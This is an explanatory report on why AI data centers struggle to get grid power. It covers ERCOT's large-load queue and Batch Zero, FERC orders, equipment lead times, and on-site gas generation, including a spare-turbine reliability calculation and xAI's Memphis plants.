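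In Texas, each transmission company used to study its own customers' requests before sending the results to ERCOT for review, so two companies could each find room on the same line without knowing about the other's customer. ERCOT (2026) found that each large new project could invalidate the studies of others that were much further along. Developers told ERCOT that predictable dates mattered as much as speed, because loans, equipment orders and construction schedules all depend on those dates (ERCOT, 2026).

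### How much of the Texas queue is real

In its April report, ERCOT (2026) sorted the 445.8 GW by how far each request had progressed:

| Status | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72.0% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21.0% |
| Main requirements met | 22 | 4.9% |
| Approved to energize but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Even the last row overstates the sites' combined demand at any one time, because it adds up each site's highest demand on record, and the sites reached those peaks at different times. When ERCOT added up each site's highest demand during April alone, the total was only 4.0 GW, or 0.9 percent of the queue.

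These shares don't show how many projects will succeed, because most of the requests are very new. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that the requests under study grew from just under 72 GW to more than 200 GW in the eleven months to October 2025, and that 80 of them were for more than a gigawatt each. The total then more than doubled again by April. Even a serious developer who applied in March could hardly have had a project running a month later.

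Measuring the success rate properly would mean following one year's applicants until each had connected or given up, as Berkeley Lab does for power plants. There is no comparable record yet for large users. If 13 percent of the April total were eventually built, the same share as for power plants, Texas would gain about 58 GW of demand, two thirds of its record peak. The share for data centers may well be higher or lower, but even if most projects in the queue fail, the rest could overwhelm the grid.

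The uncertainty makes planning difficult. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April put demand at about 368 GW in 2032, more than four times the current record, but ERCOT warned that the figure was probably too high. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that ERCOT had considered discounting proposed computing loads based on the share of earlier ones that had connected on time. ERCOT chose instead to base its transmission plans on projects that pass a stricter entry test.

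Duplicate requests inflate the queue's total. A company that wants a single 1 GW site can apply in four places, choose the utility that offers the earliest connection date and drop the other three requests. Until it does, the queue shows 4 GW of demand, 3 GW of which will never be built. *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, from Energy Central, attributes many of the "phantom" requests to the largest cloud companies shopping around in this way. Other requests are speculative. A landowner with no customer can apply in the hope that a place in the queue will raise the site's sale price.

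ERCOT has had trouble telling these cases apart. Jeff Billo, one of its vice presidents, told the board in June that it had only minimal information about many of the projects, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. AEP Texas, a large utility, now requires customers to disclose overlapping requests and pay some construction costs in advance. Texas developers also face a security requirement of $50,000 per megawatt, according to the energy data firm Enverus, which comes to $50 million for a gigawatt. That is little for a company about to spend tens of billions of dollars on a data center, but a speculator holding five gigawatt sites would need $250 million.

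A state audit may soon give a better idea of how many requests are real. ERCOT said in August that it aimed to complete the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

### Batch Zero

ERCOT is replacing one-at-a-time review with batch studies, which examine many projects together. FERC had already required grid operators elsewhere to study power plants in groups, but ERCOT is the first American grid operator to do the same for large electricity users. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the rules for the first round, called Batch Zero, on 18 June 2026. They apply to sites of 75 MW or more.

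In the example above, a batch study would start with all 1,800 MW and show that the area needs the upgrade. ERCOT could divide the existing 1,000 MW among the three projects and promise them the rest once the upgrade is finished. If one of them withdrew before the commitment deadline, ERCOT would account for that and every other withdrawal in the state in a single revision.

ERCOT first sorts projects into three groups. Those that have already completed suitable studies are "base load" and keep their capacity from those studies. (Here the term refers to a project's status, not to constant demand as it normally does.) Less advanced projects are "studied load", and the new study determines whether each receives all the power it requested, part of it, or none until a later batch. ERCOT excludes the remaining projects, which must wait for another round.

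Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, gave preliminary figures for 28 July:

| Status | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Eligible, group not yet decided | 49 | 25 |
| Excluded for lack of a dynamic model | 47 | 20 |
| Excluded for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

Forty-seven projects lost their place in the queue because they missed the deadline for submitting a dynamic model, which is a computer simulation of how a site would react to a sudden change in voltage. This kind of event disconnected many data centers in Virginia in 2024.

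The entry test removed more than half of the requested capacity, but about 205 GW remained eligible, which is still 2.4 times the record peak. Many qualifying projects are therefore likely to receive less capacity than they asked for, or receive it later.

A single site can have load in two groups. At Pecos in West Texas, the data center company Core Scientific received conditional base-load status for 300 MW already in service and conditional studied-load status for another 300 MW (The Energy Mag, *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites*). The company won't know how much of the second 300 MW it can have, or when, until Batch Zero ends.

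At the end of the study, a qualified project receives a schedule of how many megawatts it can draw in each year from 2028 to 2032. A developer that asked for 1,000 MW might get 200 MW in 2028, 500 MW in 2030 and the full amount in 2032. The developer also learns what it must pay and which transmission upgrades the project depends on. This information is much more useful to a lender than a place in the queue. Developers that plan to generate some of their own power, or that let ERCOT reduce their demand when local lines are full, can apply for separate arrangements that may connect them sooner.

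ERCOT's *Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026) gives developers 30 days after the allocations come out to decide whether to sign an interconnection agreement. Those who sign must also post security and show that they control their sites. ERCOT's *Batch Study Update* (2026) calls this step the "commitment gate". Engineers then repeat the study with only the committed projects and remove any upgrades those projects don't need.

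ERCOT planned to classify projects by 7 August but did so on 3 September, after the governor ordered checks on data center projects. The classifications are provisional, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026), and a project can still lose its place if it fails verification or leaves errors in its model uncorrected. The law firm Baker Botts warned clients in *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) that some had only three business days to dispute a reclassification. ERCOT plans to announce allocations in spring 2027, set the commitment deadline in about June and publish the final transmission plan in the fall. It expects to open the next round, Batch 1, that summer, so an excluded project probably won't receive an allocation before 2028.

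Batch Zero should greatly reduce the number of restudies but can't eliminate them, because a project that commits and later fails will still leave a gap for Batch 1 to deal with. The process allocates only transmission capacity and doesn't oblige anyone to build the power plants. AEP Texas has contracts for 41 GW of new demand by 2030, but it says the timing even for these customers depends on the resources available.

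### Waits in Northern Virginia and Britain

Published waits for large users are mostly utilities' estimates for new applicants, so they are less reliable than Berkeley Lab's measured waits for completed power plants. In Northern Virginia, Dominion paused new data center connections in part of Loudoun County in 2022 because its transmission lines there were nearly full. It resumed some within months. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Dominion expected new data centers of more than 100 MW to wait up to seven years. Amazon took less than a fifth of that time to clear the land and get 398 MW running at New Carlisle.

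The comparison overstates the delay for projects that were already under way. A developer that signed with Dominion years ago may have a much earlier connection date, and a company that buys the developer's site can take over its place in the queue. This is one reason land with a secure connection can cost far more than similar land without one.

In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that new housing in three west London boroughs might have to wait until 2035 for electricity, partly because data centers had taken up much of the remaining capacity. Britain's queue for grid connections, mainly power plants and batteries, grew to more than 700 GW, compared with the country's peak demand of roughly 45 GW.

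Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, approved a reform in April 2025 that ended the first-come, first-served connection queue. To keep a confirmed connection date, a power plant must now be ready to build, which includes having rights to its land, and must fit the government's plans for the energy system. In December 2025 the National Energy System Operator, which runs the British grid, gave priority to about 283 GW of generation and storage. Projects that failed the tests lost their confirmed dates.

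Britain required data centers and other large users to show that they were ready, but not that the country needed them. By Ofgem's count, their part of the queue grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Ofgem began consulting on tighter rules for them in 2026. Britain and Texas have both had difficulty separating serious customers from the rest, though Britain began with its power plants and Texas with its large users.

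### What the federal regulator has ordered

On the day Texas approved Batch Zero, FERC issued orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, including PJM. The orders don't apply to ERCOT, which is largely outside FERC's authority. They followed an October 2025 proposal from the Secretary of Energy, who had directed FERC to consider new rules for large loads (FERC, 2026).

FERC gave each operator 60 days to defend its existing rules or propose new ones on five subjects:

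- how to study large users' requests efficiently
- how to keep their costs from shifting to other customers
- how to treat data centers that share a site with a power plant
- what services to offer customers that can reduce their demand
- how to study new power plants that would serve large users nearby

Each operator also had 30 days to explain how it would ensure there was enough generation. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

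The law firm White & Case reads the orders as requiring large customers to guarantee a minimum payment toward transmission costs. That would protect other customers if a data center used less power than it had promised, or never opened. Ratepayer advocates from five states objected that the PJM order didn't settle who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The same upgrades make restudies contentious.

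PJM had also proposed letting data centers and other new large users connect before enough power plants were ready, without bringing new supply, if they agreed to lose power first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). Two small parts survived (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026), and the ruling left the question largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026).

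In the June orders, FERC itself told operators to offer temporary, non-firm service while upgrades were under way. It had also largely upheld an earlier finding that PJM must create new transmission services for data centers that share a site with a power plant, the National Law Review reported. FERC probably treated PJM's plan differently because those services concern the use of transmission lines, which FERC regulates. The plan would have decided which retail customers to cut off when there were too few power plants, and states have traditionally had much more say over that.

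The operators filed their answers to the June orders in November. PJM proposed studying large users and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). This could be an improvement, because a new plant beside a new data center may remove the need for a line that separate studies would have required. It would also link the two queues more closely, so a canceled power plant could disrupt the study of the data center next to it. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs.

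FERC still has to decide whether to accept these proposals, and the states in PJM's region have to decide whether data centers without new supply should lose power before other customers. How to divide the costs of the wider network is also still in dispute. In Texas, most developers in Batch Zero do not yet know how many megawatts they will get, and the rules for Batch 1 are not due to go to ERCOT's board until February 2027.

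## How long power lines, transformers and power plants take

Texas developers will learn from Batch Zero how much power they can draw in each year up to 2032. The schedules run that long mainly because many of the necessary lines and substations don't exist yet, and finishing a study doesn't speed up their construction. An item's lead time runs from ordering equipment, or starting to plan a line or plant, until it is in service. Crews can work on several items at once, so a project's total time is usually less than the sum of its lead times. The opening date depends on the critical path, the slowest chain of steps that must be done in order.

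The data center itself is rarely the slowest part. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that companies hope to have their sites running within one to two years. The large sites that Epoch AI was tracking in late 2025 took, or were projected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power. A new transmission line takes four to eight years, according to *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*, NS Energy's summary of work by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

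### Where a transmission line's years go

A utility or grid operator first has to show that the region needs the line, compare possible routes and simulate its effect on the rest of the network. If the line will serve several utilities or states, they also have to agree on how to divide the cost. Cost allocation is often contentious because the benefits are uneven and hard to measure. A line that brings cheap power to data centers in one state may raise prices slightly in the state where the power plants are.

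Getting permits is usually the slowest part of building a power line. Quartz cites a Department of Energy finding that new interstate lines typically take more than four years, and sometimes as many as 11, to get all their permits. Each state along the route may have to approve the line, and critics say that one state can block a project that its neighbors support. Before crews can start putting up towers, the developer also needs rights to every parcel of land on the route, so a few unwilling owners can force a detour or a court case.

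The Transmission Agency of Northern California says the whole process takes ten years or more on average. The IEA's range is probably lower because it covers more kinds of lines, including shorter ones that need fewer approvals. Much of the time is spent on paperwork and negotiation, so hiring more construction crews would help only a little.

The United States has been building few long power lines. Quartz gives two conflicting figures for the high-voltage lines completed in 2024, 888 miles and 322 miles, and attributes both to the consulting firm Grid Strategies. Both are far below the nearly 4,000 miles built in 2013 and the 5,000 miles a year the country is said to need. In May 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission changed the rules for planning regional lines and dividing their costs, but it has since extended the compliance deadlines, and any resulting lines are still years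 away.

A survey of power plant developers found that transmission construction was the leading cause of delays to their projects, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

### Transformers and breakers

A large power transformer can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers usually build each one to order. The research firm Wood Mackenzie found that the average lead time was 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. For generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of a power plant's output, it was 144 weeks. Since 2019, prices had risen by 77 percent for power transformers and 45 percent for generator step-up transformers.

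More recent figures show no improvement. In June 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait for generator transformers at three to four years, up from about 18 months in the past. They and Wood Mackenzie may measure lead times differently, so the gap between their estimates is not a precise measure of how much waits have grown.

High-voltage circuit breakers are also scarce. A substation can't operate safely without them, so a missing breaker, though fairly cheap, can delay a site worth billions of dollars. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise a developer 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers, breakers or network upgrades won't be ready. They don't give a separate lead time for breakers.

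Equipment makers were slow to expand their factories partly because demand had been weak for so long. Rob Gramlich, the president of Grid Strategies, told Fortune that the American electricity industry as a whole "got out of practice" at building after 25 years of little growth, and equipment makers faced the same flat market. A new factory has to stay busy for many years to repay its cost, so a manufacturer that expands for a short boom can end up with idle production lines.

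The United States now imports about 80 percent of its power transformers, so tariffs can raise prices and lengthen waits even when foreign factories have spare capacity. Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply would fall 30 percent short of demand in 2025, and its analyst Ben Boucher expected constraints to last well into the 2030s. They may ease sooner if high prices lead to more factories, but buyers planning a site for 2029 or 2030 can't count on that.

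### Gas turbines and new power plants

Building a gas plant can take as little as a year once the equipment arrives, but getting the equipment takes much longer. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from a Washington think tank, found that the order books of GE, Mitsubishi and Siemens stretched past 2028. A project that ordered a turbine in 2025 was unlikely to be running before 2030. Worldwide turbine orders rose 70 percent that year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026.

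Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that turbines now take three to four years to arrive, about the same as generator transformers. As a result, developing a gas plant takes at least four years, up from about two. Combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's exhaust heat to make steam and generate more power, take four to six years in some regions. Small engines and fuel cells can arrive sooner, which is one reason data center developers buy them for their own sites.

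The turbine shortage may be starting to ease. The same analysts warn that turbine orders may have reached a temporary peak, and they report a surge in turbines for resale. Turbine makers had some reason to be wary of expanding, since American developers built more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, just before national electricity demand stopped growing. But the signs of easing come mainly from the resale market, and the analysts still put the wait for turbines at three to four years. A resold turbine would also save little time if the plant had to wait three years for its transformer.

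Permits delay projects too, so more turbines would solve only part of the problem. In PJM, permits accounted for 29 percent of the changes to project milestones between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply chains for 23 percent. Projects there with about 24 GW of capacity, including 13.5 GW of gas, have collapsed since 2020 after signing connection agreements.

Keeping an old plant open may be the quickest way to have more capacity in 2028. When a coal plant closes, the region has to replace its accredited capacity before new plants can serve additional customers. CSIS reported that analysts in 2023 expected 70 to 100 GW of American coal plants to retire by 2035, and that owners had since postponed many closures. The delays help for a while, but about 70 percent of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old, and CSIS expects retirements to speed up again in the mid-2030s.

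Nuclear power offers a few similar opportunities. Microsoft has a deal with the power company Constellation to restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which CSIS expected in 2028. Upgrades to working reactors could add about 3 GW nationally. CSIS identified only two other closed reactors that might restart, because owners had dismantled too much of the rest. It expected the first new small reactors around 2030 and a significant contribution from them only by the mid-2030s.

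### A timeline for one invented site

Suppose a company decides on 1 January 2027 to build a 1 GW data center in a region with no spare generation. The site needs a new line and a new substation, and the utility has already finished its connection study. The durations below are assumptions based on the ranges above, and work on all four items starts at once.

| Item | Steps, in years | Total | Ready |
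|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Construction and first equipment, 2 | 2 years | January 2029 |
| Substation | Design, 0.5; transformers, 2.5; installation and testing, 0.5 | 3.5 years | July 2030 |
| Gas plant | Design and early permits, 0.5; turbines and transformers, 3.5; installation and testing, 1 | 5 years | January 2032 |
| Transmission line | Planning and cost allocation, 1.5; permits and land, 3; construction, 1.5 | 6 years | January 2033 |

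The site can't receive its full gigawatt of firm power until the line is ready in January 2033, four years after the building could have opened. Getting the substation's transformers a year earlier would not change that date, because the substation has two and a half years to spare. Cutting two years from the line would move the date up by only one year, because the company would then be waiting for the gas plant.

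A different location can remove an item from the list. At a former power station with strong lines, the gas plant would set the opening date, January 2032. If the region also had spare generation, transformers would set the date, July 2030. A developer that already owned suitable transformers and breakers could open there in January 2029, when the building was finished. Two sites of the same size can therefore open several years apart, and it can make sense to order a transformer before choosing a site.

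A utility may be able to supply the first few hundred megawatts before it finishes the power line. Estimates of how long the line, the substation and the plant will take are also uncertain. If all three were due on the same day, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of being on time, the chance of all three being on time would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

The computers can also be late. In April the IEA expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. If a site's chips won't arrive until 2030, getting electricity in 2029 won't let it start running any sooner.

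### What a year's delay costs

A gigawatt site running at full load uses 8.76 TWh a year, which costs about $526 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. That is small compared with the cost of the site. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that a typical AI data center costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else.

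Per gigawatt of facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads, Epoch put the cost at about $30 billion. If the hardware's share is the same, about $20.5 billion of that is computing hardware and $9.5 billion is buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. Suppose the hardware loses its value evenly over five years and the rest over 15:

| Per gigawatt of facility power | Cost |
|---|---|
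| Electricity for one year at $60 per MWh | $0.53 billion |
| Extra cost of paying $120 instead of $60, for one year | $0.53 billion |
| Extra cost of paying $120 instead of $60, for five years | $2.6 billion |
| Value lost by computing hardware that stands idle for a year | $4.1 billion |
| Value lost by buildings and other equipment that stand idle for a year | $0.6 billion |

On these assumptions, a company with its chips already installed could pay double for electricity for nearly eight years before the extra cost exceeded the value the chips would lose in one idle year. The comparison would reverse only if the chips lasted much longer than five years or electricity cost several times as much.

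If the company knows about a delay in advance, it wastes much less because it can put off buying the chips, but it still loses a year of business. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's prices imply annual revenue of tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt. Even $10 billion would be 19 times the extra cost of doubled electricity prices. Revenue isn't profit, and the company may earn some of the money later, but by then competitors may have better models and many of its customers.

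Musk's company paid more for power in Memphis to get it sooner. Works in Progress reports that when the company's first data center there opened in 2024, it could draw only 8 MW from the grid. Instead of waiting for more, the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. CSIS notes that it rented portable generators, which cost far more per unit of electricity than a large combined-cycle plant. CSIS also concludes that developers care much more about how soon a site can get the electricity it needs ("speed to power") than about its price or access to land.

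If power prices stayed doubled for 20 years, the extra cost would be about $10.5 billion per gigawatt, before inflation or interest. So expensive power makes most sense for the first few years, until cheaper grid power is available.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that developers increasingly have to post large financial guarantees to secure grid power, while in many cases the utility pays no penalty for delivering it late. The data center company Switch arranged a multibillion-dollar letter of credit in 2026 to back such obligations. These guarantees protect other customers if a data center fails, but they don't give the utility an incentive to deliver power faster.

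### How much capacity may be late

The IEA estimated in 2025 that grid constraints could delay around 20 percent of the data center capacity planned worldwide by 2030. It based the estimate on current congestion, connection times and grid policies in the places where companies planned to build.

Kathryn Burke, who works on energy at the insurance firm Marsh, is more pessimistic about the United States. She told Fortune that 50 to 60 percent of data center projects would miss the one-to-two-year schedule that companies hope for. She counted projects rather than capacity and included delays of every kind, so her prediction and the IEA's estimate could both be right. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think many reports of data center delays are overblown. They expect the largest developers to bypass the grid by generating their own power.

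The IEA's forecast of total data center consumption has changed little, even though companies have announced many more projects. In April 2026 it expected data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, roughly double the 485 TWh in 2025. It said equipment shortages and slow connections had made faster growth less likely in the near term, though growth after 2030 could be higher if suppliers expand. Its main annual report, the World Energy Outlook, put the 2030 figure at about 1,000 TWh in November, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). This projection assumes governments carry out their stated policies.

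Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 GW, close to Britain's peak demand. If all were running by 2030 at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, they would use about 260 to 350 TWh a year, at least half of the expected increase in data center consumption.

In some of the main growth markets, planned data centers would need more power than the market's current peak demand if companies built them all, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IEA's Outlook. Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 that the IEA named Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where plans far exceed what the grid can now support, but doesn't expect companies to build every project. Developers have looked to the Nordic countries for their plentiful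 energy, yet Denmark and Finland are on the list.

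## Generating electricity on the site

A developer that would otherwise wait years for a power line can build a power plant beside its data center. Elon Musk's xAI did this in Memphis in 2024, when many energy experts thought the idea impractical. By 2026, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had plans for large sites that would generate their own power, nearly all of it from natural gas.

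### Four kinds of self-supply

Companies call all of these sites "behind the meter", but the sites depend on the grid to very different degrees. An off-grid plant has no working connection to the grid and must meet the site's whole demand at every moment. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run off-grid on more than 500 gas engines, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026).

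A bridge plant supplies the site until the utility's connection is ready, then usually becomes the backup. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Cleanview's survey of such projects, Thomas describes a Meta data center in El Paso that will use 813 small gas generators with a total capacity of 366 MW. The generators will run without a grid connection for five years and may connect afterward.

A grid-parallel plant shares the load with the grid. For example, a 1,000 MW data center might have 1,200 MW of its own generation and permission to import 250 MW. The utility then has to supply at most a quarter of the site's demand, but if the whole plant fails, the site must cut its demand by 750 MW or find another source.

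Co-location puts the data center beside an existing power station. In May 2026 Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 760 MW data center and a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. Co-location can be quick because the plant is already built, but in this case it can leave the rest of the region with up to 760 MW less power than before. A new off-grid plant does not change the region's spare capacity.

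### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants with turbines of around 400 MW each, which turn more than 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. They take two years or more to build after the turbines arrive, so most developers buy smaller machines. Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, compared the main options in December 2025:

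| Equipment | Size of one unit | Delivery time | Cost per kW | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 | 33–40% |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 | 33–40% |
| Reciprocating engine (like a very large car engine) | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | about 40% |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | Weeks to install | $3,000–4,000 | 49–57% |

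The efficiencies are approximate. The turbine efficiencies are inferred from the analysts' estimate that a combined-cycle plant gets 50 to 80 percent more electricity from the same fuel. The engine efficiency is inferred from a Texas gas contract large enough to run about 750 MW of engines.

The turbine delivery times are already out of date. By September 2026 manufacturers had no free slots until after 2030. Some buyers were paying 16 percent above the fixed price, or 46 percent with all costs included, to take over another customer's slot. Orders have therefore shifted toward reciprocating engines, which utilities rarely want. Engines are more efficient than turbines at part load, but a site needs many of them. A 2 GW plant with about 500 engines would need more than 2,000 minor services a year, or about 40 a week.

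Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit very little nitrogen oxide (NOx), the pollutant that most often complicates a gas plant's permit. They cost about twice as much as turbines, and each stack of cells lasts only five or six years. The largest fuel cell plants running in 2025 produced tens of megawatts. Bloom Energy, which has nearly all the orders, could make about 1 GW of fuel cells a year in mid-2026 and hoped to double that by December.

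All of these machines emit carbon dioxide. Burning natural gas releases about 53 kg per million British thermal units, so a gigawatt of gas engines running all year would emit about 4 million tonnes.

Solar panels with batteries avoid fuel and emissions, but they need far more land. If panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, a steady gigawatt takes at least 4 GW of them, or about 24,000 acres at six acres per megawatt. Supplying that gigawatt through 16 hours of darkness would take 16,000 MWh of batteries, and a cloudy week would take much more. The data center company Crusoe has run a small version in Nevada since June 2025, with 12 MW of solar and 63 MWh of used car batteries. It reported 99.2 percent availability over seven months, with the grid as backup.

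Batteries and solar panels also make short circuits harder to stop. A circuit breaker detects a short circuit by the resulting surge of current. Turbines and engines can supply five to ten times their normal current, but the electronics in batteries, solar plants and fuel cells limit them to about 1.2 to 2 times. An off-grid site without spinning generators needs extra equipment so that its breakers work reliably.

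A nuclear plant has no such problem and emits no carbon dioxide, but it can't be built soon. *The Rise of AI*, a 2025 report from the National Center for Energy Analytics that is sympathetic to gas, predicts that gas will dominate for two to five years and that new nuclear plants will become feasible in five to ten. Reactor size is another difficulty. The power company Fermi America plans four reactors in Texas totaling 4.5 GW. One of them could supply a gigawatt-scale cluster, except when shut down for refueling.

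### How many spare machines a gigawatt needs

The American grid is available about 99.93 percent of the time on average, or all but about six hours a year. It is this reliable because thousands of generators back one another up, so an off-grid site has to buy its own spare generators.

Take a 1,000 MW site that uses 35 MW turbines. It needs 29 running, because 28 produce only 980 MW. If each turbine is available 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, all 29 will be available only 0.95^29 of the time, or 23 percent. With n turbines installed, the chance of having enough is:

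P(at least 29 available) = sum over k from 29 to n of C(n, k) × 0.95^k × 0.05^(n−k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k turbines from n. The formula gives:

| Turbines installed | Total capacity | Time with full power | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1,015 MW | 22.6% | 6,780 |
| 32 | 1,120 MW | 92.6% | 647 |
| 34 | 1,190 MW | 99.4% | 55 |
| 35 | 1,225 MW | 99.85% | 13 |
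| 36 | 1,260 MW | 99.97% | 3 |

The site therefore needs 36 turbines to have full power 99.9 percent of the time. The seven spares would cost $417 million to $490 million at the prices above.

Larger machines need proportionally more backup. Three 400 MW turbines could carry the same load, but if each is available 95 percent of the time, it would take six, or 2,400 MW, to reach 99.9 percent. Four would reach 98.6 percent. Accepting that lower figure would save 800 MW of heavy turbines, but only one or two of the small ones. The small turbines' lower backup requirement is one reason developers accept their poor fuel efficiency.

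How much a shortage matters also depends on what the computers are doing. In about four fifths of the 55 hours when a 34-turbine plant falls short, it is missing only one turbine and still produces 980 MW. A cluster that can slow its chips by 2 percent loses almost no work in those hours. After a complete outage, a training run can restart from its last saved copy, but a chatbot's users lose the service. Microsoft has accepted less backup at its grid-powered Fairwater site in Atlanta, which has no on-site generation for its GPUs.

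Reliability estimates that assume turbines fail independently are too optimistic wherever one event can stop many of them. A target of 99.9 percent allows 8.8 hours a year without full power. A single gas pipeline that fails for one day every two years would cause an average of 12 hours of lost power a year, however many spare turbines the site had. Severe cold can interrupt the fuel supply, and hot weather reduces the output of every turbine at once. Developers can protect a site with a second pipeline, stored fuel or a grid connection. Batteries can cover short interruptions, but they typically supply power for only two to four hours.

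### What self-supply costs

On-site power usually costs more than grid power, mainly because the plant needs spare turbines. If the 36 turbines cost $1,850 per kilowatt and the developer borrows the money at 10 percent over ten years, the payments come to about $43 per megawatt-hour. Gas at $4 per million British thermal units adds about $37. The total is about $80 before maintenance, compared with the $60 assumed earlier for grid power. A plant that runs for only three years before the site gets a grid connection would cost more per megawatt-hour, unless the owner could resell the turbines or use them in place of diesel backup.

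A plant can also pay for itself quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for an off-grid site with 1 GW of IT power costs about $5 billion. They argue that a company selling access to its models can earn $100 billion a year from that gigawatt, which would repay the plant in about 20 days. Thomas and Pandey and colleagues use a figure of $10 billion to $12 billion a year, based on what cloud companies earn per gigawatt. The lower figure is the safer guide, because the higher one depends on selling a whole gigawatt of output at today's prices. Even at the lower figure, the plant costs only five or six months of revenue.

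The developer still has to raise money before it has revenue. Lenders want a signed tenant, tenants want a credible opening date, and the developer can't offer one without paying deposits on equipment. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that Fermi America said its giant Texas project was under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months because the project had no tenant.

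### Orders, plans and running plants

Estimates of how much on-site power is coming in the United States range from about 2 GW to 90 GW, because they measure different things:

| What the figure counts | Capacity | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Binding equipment orders, September 2026 | 75 GW | Holbrook and colleagues |
| Projects announced but not yet permitted, mid-2026 | 53.3 GW | Thomas |
| Projects with permits, mid-2026 | 32.5 GW | Thomas |
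| Power plants under construction, mid-2026 | 1.1 GW | Thomas |
| Power plants operating, mid-2026 | 2.0 GW | Thomas |

SemiAnalysis counts orders that manufacturers have received for AI data centers and assigns them to particular projects, leaving out projects that companies have only announced. Cleanview instead finds projects in permits, company filings and press releases, and checks their progress in satellite images. Its four categories add up to about 90 GW at 59 sites. In February, the first edition of Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 56 GW at 46 sites.

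Orders total about twice the capacity that Cleanview counts as permitted, under construction or operating. SemiAnalysis probably knows of some orders that don't appear in public documents, but many buyers have evidently ordered machines for sites without permits. Orders also include spare machines, so 75 GW of equipment can't supply 75 GW of demand.

The two firms agree more closely on how much capacity will be operating. Cleanview expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of 2026, and SemiAnalysis expected about 3 GW. However, SemiAnalysis measures the IT power that the plants serve, and supplying 3 GW of IT power takes more than 3 GW of generators. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports a worldwide count from March of 2 GW operating and about 114 GW planned.

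Forecasts of on-site generation vary widely. Cleanview thinks 5 to 13 GW could be running by the end of 2027. Enverus expects on-site plants to serve 22.5 GW of new data center demand between 2026 and 2030, about 36 percent of all American additions (Haubert 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). That would make on-site power a major source of supply, but it is less than a third of the capacity on order, so many of the machines would have to arrive after 2030, serve as backup or go to other buyers.

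### The Colossus plants around Memphis

About three quarters of the capacity that Cleanview found operating in mid-2026 belonged to Musk's xAI. The company began bringing gas generators to Memphis on trailers in June 2024, and the first chips at Colossus 1 were running by early September. It was soon operating as many as 35 turbines without air permits, and applied for them only about six months after starting, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*.

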